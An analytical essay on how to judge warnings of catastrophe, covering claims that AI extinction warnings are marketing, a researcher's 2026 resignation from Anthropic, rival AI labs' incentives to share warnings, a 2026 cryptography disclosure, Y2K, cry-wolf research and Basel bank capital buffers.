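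Someone who expects human extinction cannot profit from a bet that pays out afterwards, but they can take the money first and agree to repay it if the catastrophe does not happen. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if people were still living on Earth's surface at the start of 2030. The bet is only weak evidence that Yudkowsky believes his warnings, because the stakes are small and someone who expected no catastrophe might accept the same terms as a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation.

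Giving up pay or shares is a stronger signal of sincerity. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he thought this would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares away. His refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that his forecasts are accurate.

### Is the talk of doom a sales pitch?

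In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Boston College media scholar Michael Serazio argues that extreme danger advertises extreme power. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". He says AI companies badly need this advertising because the technology is enormously expensive, the business model is still speculative, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. He concludes that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the people giving them intend it.

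The premise about power is plausible for investors, but Serazio doesn't measure how warnings affect sales or share prices. Fear also puts people off, and he describes AI as deeply unpopular. The companies don't act as if more fear were always better, either. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both firms as assuring governments that their models don't pose unacceptable risks while they courted Wall Street. Serazio accepts that the risks can be real even when the warnings are advertising.

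A more political version holds that the warnings protect companies from regulation. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, argues this in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). Tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI companies, he argues, instead draw attention to future catastrophes, so that discrimination and deepfakes look minor and only the companies seem able to control the technology. He notes that no executive who signed the 2023 pause letter paused. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning and praised voluntary rules, and months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

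The executives' failure to pause counts against them, although a company might sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone. The sequence of events in Brussels doesn't show that the warnings caused the weakening. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 also included new duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, as one would expect if the warnings had made regulation stricter. Kayser-Bril argues that the AI companies' strategy is new because the nuclear industry always played down its own risks, but that contrast also suggests that frightening people is usually bad for business.

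Philip Ball blames the industry for setting the terms of the debate. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he writes that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best and hardly ask where their claims come from. This is a fair complaint about journalism, and it applies equally when company insiders say that AI is safe.

People who defend the warnings reply that many warners have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and some of the best-known warners are university professors. This answers the charge that the warnings are company advertising, but professors and campaigners can still gain attention, grants and book sales. Gary Marcus estimates that campaigners against extinction risk have raised close to a billion dollars or more. An older, weaker reply concerns the charge that Elon Musk talked about danger to increase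 sales. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) points out that he gave $10 million to AI safety two years before anyone made the accusation, but that was a small sum for Musk, and he could easily have paid it even if he were insincere.

Defenders also point out that warnings invite regulation. After Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, which a company that only wanted publicity would hardly want. But large companies can gain from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, so it matters what a warner asks for. A company has much less to gain from a limit on its own largest models than from a licensing system, which might protect its position.

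Competitors make the charge too. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing", according to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026). Altman had an interest in playing down a rival's model. In September OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities of its own Astra model to trusted testers.

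### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He added that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private. The posts reached more than 100 million people within about a day, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

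Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, but had been at Anthropic for only four months. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Scoop*, that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Someone who wanted only publicity could have waited, collected the shares and then written the same post, so his early departure is good evidence that he was sincere. However, he still held shares in OpenAI, so he stood to gain if talk of doom raises the value of AI companies and to lose if it leads to a halt.

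Evan Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was right about what people at Anthropic believed, and gave his own estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to "solve alignment for superintelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, shortened this to "has no plan yet", a broader claim. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account.

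Marcus rejects the extinction forecast, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he defended Coxon against false claims about his career, including one that he was an entry-level employee. Marcus thought Coxon could testify to what people at the companies were thinking. But he saw less reason to believe that people at these companies know much about how the world works outside their technical field, including how wars are fought, and he had never seen any of them explain convincingly how a hostile AI would kill every human.

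The table applies this distinction to Coxon's main claims.

| Claim | What Coxon could know | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers believe AI could kill everyone | He heard colleagues say so | Three Anthropic researchers backed him publicly |
| Executives are more afraid than they sound in the press | He heard some of them | Very little, unless others who were present speak |
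| Competition makes companies cut corners | He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but feared it would | Whether companies skip steps in their published procedures |
| AI will soon be able to "hack anything" | He had worked with recent models | Tests by outside researchers |
| AI could kill everyone by 2030 | No more than other AI researchers | Only smaller events expected to come first |

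Coxon's evidence is weaker for the claims further down the table, although the last one got most of the attention. His remark that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety went against the story he was telling, which makes him more believable on the other points. Marcus also thinks that ten years of such warnings have mostly made the AI companies richer. That would be a reason to regret the warnings, but it doesn't affect whether they are true.

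### When insiders agree

Hubinger, Marks and Benton are good witnesses to what people at Anthropic believe, because each can report on their own views and conversations. Their testimony is much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone, because if they are wrong, they are likely to be wrong in the same way, like the ten researchers in the earlier example who had all read the same three papers.

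Statisticians measure this with the correlation $\rho$ between people's errors. If $n$ people's estimates are equally reliable, their average is as accurate as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, ten insiders are worth 1.8 independent ones. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them is ever worth more than two. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI researchers, but a shared employer and shared reading would tend to make it high.

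Selection bias adds to the problem, as it does among forecasters. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that presented itself as more careful, which probably attracts worried people. Colleagues who think the danger is negligible have little reason to post about it. But very worried people may refuse to work at an AI company, so a survey of its staff could understate concern among people who understand the technology.

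Later warners may also be copying earlier ones. Suppose several people each have private evidence that points the right way two times in three, and that danger and safety seem equally likely at first. If the first two people both say "dangerous", the odds are 4 to 1 for danger. A third person whose own evidence says "safe" should halve the odds to 2 to 1 and still say "dangerous". Everyone after that also says "dangerous" whatever their own evidence, so their statements add no new information. Economists call this an information cascade.

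Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe a related idea, the availability cascade, in which people find a claim plausible because they keep hearing it. This can happen to a true claim as easily as to a false one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, uses the idea to help explain why Coxon's post reached over 100 million views when Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had reached 6.1 million. More senior people had said much the same thing before Coxon, and opposition to data centres had since made the public more willing to listen. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore not evidence that he was right.

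Hinton has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Ball reports that when a BBC interviewer asked Hinton about Hubinger's estimate, he called it "not unreasonable." Hinton's earlier figure is somewhat independent evidence because he reached it at another company and by another route, but his comment on Hubinger's figure adds almost nothing to that evidence. Researchers could learn more by asking many insiders at several companies, including those who aren't worried, to privately write down their estimates and give their reasons.

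### Warnings between rivals

AI companies also have to decide whether to believe each other. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), considers two competing companies, each with a private early-warning system. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A company that receives a warning has to consider that its rival may be exaggerating the risk to slow it down.

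The model produces what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system stays in an old state after the conditions that put it there have changed. The companies keep their thresholds for action too high because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings don't lead them to act together. As a simplified example, suppose a safety project costs each company 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20. Under the cost-loss rule, the project is worthwhile if the risk is above 5 percent. If a company that acts alone also loses a lead worth 9 units, its threshold rises to 50 percent. At a risk of 30 percent, both companies would be better off if both acted, but neither will act first.

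The paper finds that companies can destroy trust by choosing which evidence to show a rival, even though showing evidence should help. Suppose a company runs 20 safety tests, each with a 5 percent chance of an alarming result if the model is harmless and a 50 percent chance if it is dangerous. An alarming result from a single test announced in advance has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the company runs all 20 and discloses only an alarming result, the ratio falls to about 1.6, because a harmless model would produce at least one such result 64 percent of the time. A rival who doesn't know how many tests were run should assume a ratio close to the lower figure, even if the result is genuine.

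The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. A rival that has similar models and runs similar tests can check whether the result is typical. A warning is therefore least credible when it comes from a company far ahead of everyone else, though that company may be the first to see a new danger.

Companies may withhold even verifiable warnings, because publishing one also reveals their progress to rivals. In Ding's model, a company finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. Publishing lets defenders protect themselves, but a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. Advanced companies lose more when that happens, so they stay silent more often.

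Suppose that 60 percent of dangerous findings come from advanced companies, and that a rival will speed up if it thinks the company issuing a warning is at least 50 percent likely to be advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced company loses 2 units and a less advanced one loses 1, while publishing is worth 1 unit before any losses. By Ding's formulas, the rival speeds up after a quarter of warnings. If a government subsidy doubles the value of publishing, the number of warnings doubles and the rival speeds up after half of them, so it speeds up four times as often overall. An observer who looked only at the published warnings would notice nothing wrong, because the share from advanced companies stays at 50 percent.

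Ding also shows that if a company's only reward for publishing is a lower risk of a shared accident, its voluntary warnings always reduce that risk on balance. The company would keep quiet if it expected its rival's reaction to do more harm than the defenders' work did good. Outside rewards, such as a subsidy, remove this guarantee, and publicity that attracts investors would presumably do the same.

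Other models of AI races are also pessimistic about partial openness. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, summarises one in which detecting sooner whether a rival has stopped can at first make matters worse at middling levels of trust, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that even a limited disaster would not slow a winner-takes-all race unless it led governments to change what the companies stand to gain or lose. Both models simplify how companies behave, and nobody has tested their results on real ones.

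### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, published a joint statement warning that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government and were not publishing their methods. They said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

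Outsiders can't check the mathematics, so they must rely on other evidence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already said on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that it concerned algorithms now in use but would not name them, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The agency has no AI model to sell, so its statement largely answers the charge that the warning was marketing. But it had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its statement gives outsiders a second check only if British mathematicians repeated the work. Otherwise it mostly restates the American one.

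The National Security Agency (NSA), the American partner, is also a useful witness because it had a reason to keep quiet. It spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and a public hint that current encryption has a flaw may lead its targets to change their systems. It still urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to the new standards faster. The two companies also took on work sooner than planned, moving the same change in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. A company that had made up the weakness would gain little from doing this work early, although it would have had to do it eventually.

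The companies' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They reported separate discoveries but didn't say in the statement that both had found the same weakness, so neither has necessarily confirmed the other's result.

In July, Anthropic had taken the opposite approach and published its findings in detail. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), from Cryptography Engineering, explains that the HAWK result was easy to check because the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone can watch it recover the keys. The AES result only makes an attack faster, so experts have to study the argument. Even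 when a computer has checked a proof, an expert may need to confirm that it proves the right statement.

A company with a complete attack could therefore prove that it has one, without revealing the method, by breaking a challenge that outsiders set. A partial weakness is harder to demonstrate this way.

Secrecy also made the warning harder to understand. On 30 November Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on the newer standards, but independent cryptographers called the attack impractical. Two days later the NSA issued its urgent advice, and on the same day it and two other US government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged.

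Some evidence about dangerous AI could go through similar channels. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes support among workshop participants for publishing general findings and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. Participants also suggested legal protection for companies that report a danger before they have a remedy, since companies may otherwise keep quiet. Sharing details confidentially would work for a test result, because an agency can repeat the test in private, but not for Hubinger's 10 percent, which has no secret measurement behind it for an agency to check.

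### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy proposed a checklist for recognising people whose warnings deserve a hearing. They call these people Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. They studied people who had warned of disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and looked for features of the warning, the warner, the decision-makers and the critics. The warner is typically a proven technical expert who relies on data, questions accepted opinion and feels personally responsible. He or she may also be anxious or hard to get on with. The warning often describes something that has never happened before or sounds outlandish.

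Coxon fits parts of this description. He gave up money, apparently out of a sense of responsibility, and warned of something unprecedented. But he offered little data, and his expertise doesn't cover how an extinction would happen. Hubinger has more relevant expertise, since alignment is his field, but he published a number without a calculation behind it. The researchers who found the cryptographic weaknesses have the strongest data and expertise, but their warning is the least outlandish. Neither they nor Coxon are Cassandras in the sense of the myth, because governments acted quickly on the researchers' warning, and Coxon's got more than 100 million views and had senators calling for action.

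The checklist is a weak test of whether a warning is true because Clarke and Eddy built it mainly from people who proved to be right, much as Bezemer compiled his list of economists who foresaw the 2008 crisis. Cranks are also often anxious, at odds with prevailing opinion and sure that something unprecedented is coming. If 80 percent of true Cassandras and 60 percent of cranks have one of these traits, its likelihood ratio is only 1.3. Technical expertise and good data are probably much rarer among cranks, so those two items deserve most of the weight.

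Judging a warning by the personal qualities of whoever gives it can mislead. *Warnings*, by Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, includes Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst who warned about Citigroup in 2007, among its Cassandras, but in 2010 she predicted a wave of defaults by American cities and states that never came. Her personal qualities had not changed, so a checklist of them would have given both warnings about the same rating. An investor who examined the finances of the cities and states had a better chance of telling the two warnings apart.

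## Whether false alarms were false, and whether people stop listening

The wave of defaults that Whitney forecast in 2010 never came, so her forecast counts as a false alarm. But it is unfair to count a warning as false if people acted on it and prevented the disaster. Critics who say that AI warners have cried wolf assume that a warning was wrong if no disaster followed, and that listeners stop responding after enough such warnings. Researchers have tested both assumptions, and neither holds up well as a general rule.

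### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a warner watches 1,000 country-years in which 40 crises would start if nobody acted. The warner signals before 30 of them and gives 60 false alarms in the other 960 country-years. The table shows how this record changes when governments react to the signals.

| | Crises that happen | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
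| Nobody reacts | 40 | 75% | 6.3% | 33% |
| Governments prevent 20 of the 30 | 20 | 50% | 8.2% | 11% |
| Governments prevent all 30 | 10 | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |

The warner is equally skilful in every row. In the last row, the warnings prevented three quarters of all crises, yet every signal looks false and the only crises that occurred are those the warner missed.

Berg and Pattillo worry that published crisis models are subject to a version of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's point that a statistical pattern can break down once people act on it. They add that policymakers tend to respond to the most obvious indicators from the previous crisis. Reactions can also make a warning come true, because investors who all watch the same figure may flee when it worsens and cause a crisis that would not otherwise have happened. These reactions don't explain the model's weak results before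 the Asian crisis, since governments had had almost no time to react to it.

Because some warnings do avert disasters, people whose warnings were wrong can claim that theirs did too. That claim is credible only if people did something that could have prevented the harm, and if there is evidence of the danger apart from the warning itself. For example, no leading AI company paused after the 2023 pause letter, so a pause cannot explain why no catastrophe followed.

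### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and would have treated 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s engineers warned that payrolls, bank records and control systems would fail, and some commentators expected power cuts and economic collapse. By a commonly quoted estimate, companies and governments spent about $300 billion worldwide on the problem, roughly a third of it in the United States. Programmers widened the year fields to four digits, made programs read low numbers such as 05 as 2005, or replaced systems they could not repair.

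Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The power stayed on and the banks opened. But some of the failures were serious for the people affected. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and gave them wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less on preparation than the United States or Britain and had no more trouble. An estimated 1.5 million small American businesses did nothing to prepare, yet on the first working day of 2000 the federal agency that supports small businesses received about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly its normal number.

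People who did the repairs reply that these places benefited from other people's work. Software makers had already fixed the products that late starters used, and countries that spent less were often less dependent on computers. Programmers at large banks had also found real date faults while testing systems that handled millions of payments.

Both sides are partly right about Y2K because they are judging different warnings. The warning that date faults would cause failures unless they were fixed was right, and the faults programmers found are direct evidence for it. The forecast of general collapse was probably wrong even if the world had spent much less, since many unrepaired computers kept working and people could often fix a failure within days. Repairing the big, interconnected systems in advance was probably worthwhile, but many small offices could have waited to see what broke. Nobody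 can settle how much of the $300 billion was wasted, because no country as dependent on computers as the United States left its main systems unrepaired.

The cryptography warning of December 2026 could end the same way. If governments and companies replace the weak algorithms in time, nothing will happen, and some people will call the warning a false alarm. But Anthropic and OpenAI could publish the attacks once the old algorithms are out of use, and mathematicians could check whether the attacks would have worked. An AI company that finds and removes a dangerous behaviour could keep the old version of the model so that outsiders can later check how it would have behaved.

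### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precautionary regulation often publish lists of scares that they say came to nothing. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) checked such claims. They collected 88 cases by searching the literature and interviewing people from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books by critics.

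They counted a case as a true false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later science showed, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose it. High confidence meant at least 67 percent. They relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national agencies, and then on the research literature. Only four cases passed:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it wrongly expected a crop disease to return.
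- In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because officials believed that it caused cancer in people.
- US regulators were slow to allow the irradiation of food, which kills germs and which later reviews found safe.

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's later account of the review, reports that about a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. One was acid rain, which critics had dismissed but which damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. The evidence on another third was still uncertain. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted, or the critics had looked at only one of several risks. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

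Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that under their criteria, even non-existent risks could count as real. He says they treated cautious upper-limit assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Their discussion of nuclear power supports his complaint. One reason they give for rejecting the claim that Americans overreacted to the danger of reactor accidents is that nuclear electricity was expensive, but a high price doesn't make a safety warning correct.

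The rule about uncertain cases matters even more to the result. False alarms make up under 5 percent of the cases (4 of 88), but the share would be nearly 40 percent if every uncertain case proved harmless. The review also excludes alarms that regulators ignored, which is reasonable for judging regulation but wrong for judging the people who gave the warnings. For example, it leaves out the 1998 study of 12 children that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, because no government restricted the vaccine. Vaccination rates in Britain fell because parents believed the warning, and large studies later found no link.

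The 88 cases also come from people looking for overreactions, so they can't give a false-alarm rate for warnings in general. The review is better evidence about lists of past panics. When someone cites such a list to dismiss fears about AI, a good part of the alarms on it were probably real or remain unresolved.

A false alarm can also have been worth acting on. In early 1976 a new flu strain, similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. A major epidemic had followed every previous new strain. The 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion, and the government set aside $135 million for vaccine. If vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, it was worthwhile under the cost-loss rule when the chance of a pandemic was above about 7 percent.

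That calculation leaves out the people the vaccination programme harmed, including some who died. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Others thought distribution would take too long. In 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks. About 40 million of 200 million Americans received the vaccine, and the epidemic never arrived. Storing the vaccine would have avoided most of the harm, but it would have slowed the response if the epidemic had come.

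### Crying wolf in the laboratory

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz gathered much of the early evidence that people stop responding to warnings after false alarms. In one set-up, volunteers received three warnings of an electric shock over three minutes and could protect themselves at any time. Most of those who did so acted straight after the first warning. Breznitz found that false alarms weakened both people's fear and their protective behaviour, and he tried to separate the two effects. The distinction matters because someone who is no longer frightened may still take shelter.

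LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested what happens when a warner tries to win back trust by warning less often. Students played managers who decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and an untreated freeze cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20 percent. A computer aid advised them, and its threshold for recommending salt varied between groups. Some students also saw the probability of a freeze. The table gives the results from LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. The last two columns show the average expected cost per night of the students' decisions.

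| Aid advises salting above | Share of advice to salt that was a false alarm | Cost, advice only | Cost, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

Even the best possible threshold, 20 percent, produced false alarms nearly two thirds of the time. Raising it to 30 percent did not significantly change the students' decisions, their trust or how often they followed the advice. Adding the probability to the advice at the 20 percent threshold saved $59 a night, closing almost half the gap between their decisions and perfect ones.

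Students' trust was a poor guide to an aid's quality. They trusted the aid with the 40 percent threshold at least as much as any other, although someone who always followed it would have finished with nothing, compared with $15,000 for the 20 percent aid. So a warner can gain trust by staying silent too often, as economic forecasters do before recessions.

Bolton and Katok found a similar benefit from stating probabilities. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018), students played 100 rounds in which they either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. Most were inclined to take the risk when the cost was 75 tokens. When they saw the probability of a loss, they paid in 88 percent of the rounds where they should have, compared with 62 percent when they saw only a recommendation to pay.

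Bolton and Katok estimate that each earlier mistake lowered the odds that a player would follow the next advice to abandon the usual choice by about 9 percent in the version with bare recommendations and 5 percent in the version with probabilities. They count both missed losses and false alarms as mistakes. In a second experiment, explaining the formula behind the advice made little difference.

Stating a low probability can discourage people from taking precautions. In an earlier version of the road-salting game, LeClerc found that when the chance of a freeze was roughly 17 to 23 percent, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast, although salting was the better choice. People who hear that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone may likewise be reassured. LeClerc suggests comparing the risk with its usual level, but notes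 that such comparisons can make people overcautious.

### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings give researchers a test outside the laboratory, because about three quarters of US warnings are false alarms and the share varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, adjusting for other differences between them. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. Longer notice of a tornado had an effect of about the same size, so they concluded that forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes.

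Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe whether people ignored warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events. In counties where the share of false alarms was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that people had done anything in response to the warning were about 18 percent lower. But having no family emergency plan was associated with as large a drop in those odds as a false alarm share 38 points higher.

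Nearly two thirds of the people interviewed rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict what its residents believed, so it is unclear how that share could have changed their behaviour. Something else about those counties may explain the result. The evidence is also limited because the 804 people came from 17 places, which provide only about 17 different values for the local share of false alarms.

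A larger study of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found that neither a county's share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely notice more false alarms. However, the surveys relied on people's memories. For about 30 percent of the sample, every warning in the previous five years had been false, which left few places with accurate warnings for comparison.

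Trainor and colleagues report that most earlier studies, including work on hurricanes and floods, also found no effect. In a briefing note, the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) says that warnings of hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time, a more definite claim than the evidence allows.

Feedback probably matters more than personal burden in explaining why the studies disagree. The students paid for each false alarm, but personal burden fits the field studies badly. Evacuating for a hurricane is much more of a burden than spending a few minutes in a basement, yet the evidence of a crying-wolf effect is stronger for tornadoes. The students also learned after every round whether the alarm had been false, while the US weather service doesn't tell the public when a tornado warning was a false alarm. People who do notice may forgive a reasonable mistake. When Trainor and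 colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a sensible warning that didn't come true, and 35 percent described one that nobody should have given.

These results suggest that the public will probably tire of warnings about AI slowly. Most of the warnings have no date, so people seldom learn that one was false, and hearing one requires almost nothing of them. Governments and companies may tire sooner, because they have to pay for safety measures and their staff may keep track of which warnings came true.

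### Public concern about AI

Concern about AI in the United States has not fallen as the warnings have accumulated. In Pew Research Center surveys that asked the same question, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and it was still 50 percent in 2025.

More recent polls also show widespread worry. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 64 percent held that view, while 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly.

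None of this shows that false alarms are harmless. The 2026 polls asked different questions from Pew's, so their results can't be used to extend Pew's trend. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may be worried about jobs or electricity bills rather than catastrophe, and Lichtenberg reports that opinion on data centres turned sharply negative in February and March 2026. AI systems also became much more capable over the same years, which could have raised concern faster than old warnings lowered it. Few warnings of an AI catastrophe set a deadline that has already passed, so people have had little chance to see one fail.

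Concern also does not always lead to action. Trainor and colleagues' respondents thought false alarms were rare, but those in counties with many of them still did less when a warning came. A better test would randomly assign people to read about several past AI warnings, some with predicted dates that had passed, before they all read the same new one. Researchers could then compare how many in each group believed the new warning and would pay for a specific safety measure.

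## How financial institutions turn warnings into action

When an indicator points to a banking crisis, officials have to decide for everyone whether to act, years ahead, while credit is flowing and most people are happy about it. Bank regulators have tried to make this easier by agreeing on part of the decision in advance. Their main attempt is the countercyclical capital buffer in the Basel III banking standards, which they agreed on after the 2008 crisis.

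A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in or left in, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set the minimum as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. The countercyclical capital buffer adds up to 2.5 percentage points to that minimum during a credit boom. Regulators remove it when the boom turns to bust, so that banks can take losses and keep lending. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) describes this protection as the buffer's purpose and any slowing of the boom as a side benefit.

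### From the gap to the buffer

The buffer is based on an indicator called the credit-to-GDP gap. To calculate it, a regulator divides the total debt of households and non-financial companies, from all lenders, by GDP. The regulator then estimates the ratio's long-run trend with a Hodrick-Prescott filter, which fits a smooth line to the data. Each quarter's trend uses only data up to that quarter. The gap is the ratio minus the trend, in percentage points of GDP.

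Below a gap of 2 points the suggested buffer is zero, and above 10 points it is the full 2.5 percent. In between it rises in a straight line:

$$\text{buffer}=2.5\%\times\frac{\text{gap}-2}{8}$$

A gap of 6 points is halfway between the thresholds and gives a buffer of 1.25 percent. A bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another £2.5 billion of capital.

The Committee's figures for Britain show how the guide would have worked before 2008. The last column follows from the formula.

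| Quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio | Trend | Gap | Suggested buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q2 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007 Q3 (crisis begins) | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The gap crossed the lower threshold three years before the crisis and reached the upper one a year before. Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase. A regulator who followed the guide and gave full notice would therefore have had the whole buffer in place only when the crisis began, or slightly later, because the figures take months to arrive.

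The guide is much worse at showing when to remove the buffer. By early 2009 British banks badly needed relief, but the gap was still widening, partly because the ratio rises when GDP falls. The Committee tells regulators to rely on other evidence for this decision, such as bank losses and market stress. They can cut the buffer immediately, and the Committee recommends saying how long the cut will last.

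### How regulators chose 2 and 10

The Committee wanted the lower threshold to be low enough that the gap would cross it two to three years before a crisis, giving banks time to raise capital, but high enough that banks would need no extra capital in normal times. It wanted the upper threshold low enough that the buffer would reach its maximum before major crises, such as Japan's in the 1990s.

It then looked back at 24 banking crises. The gap averaged more than 2 points in the year before 19 of them, including all nine that the Committee classed as very severe. Most of the crises the guide missed had reached banks through their foreign business. Before the 2007–08 crisis, credit was about 11 points below trend in Germany and 6 below in Japan, so neither country's regulators would have had a signal.

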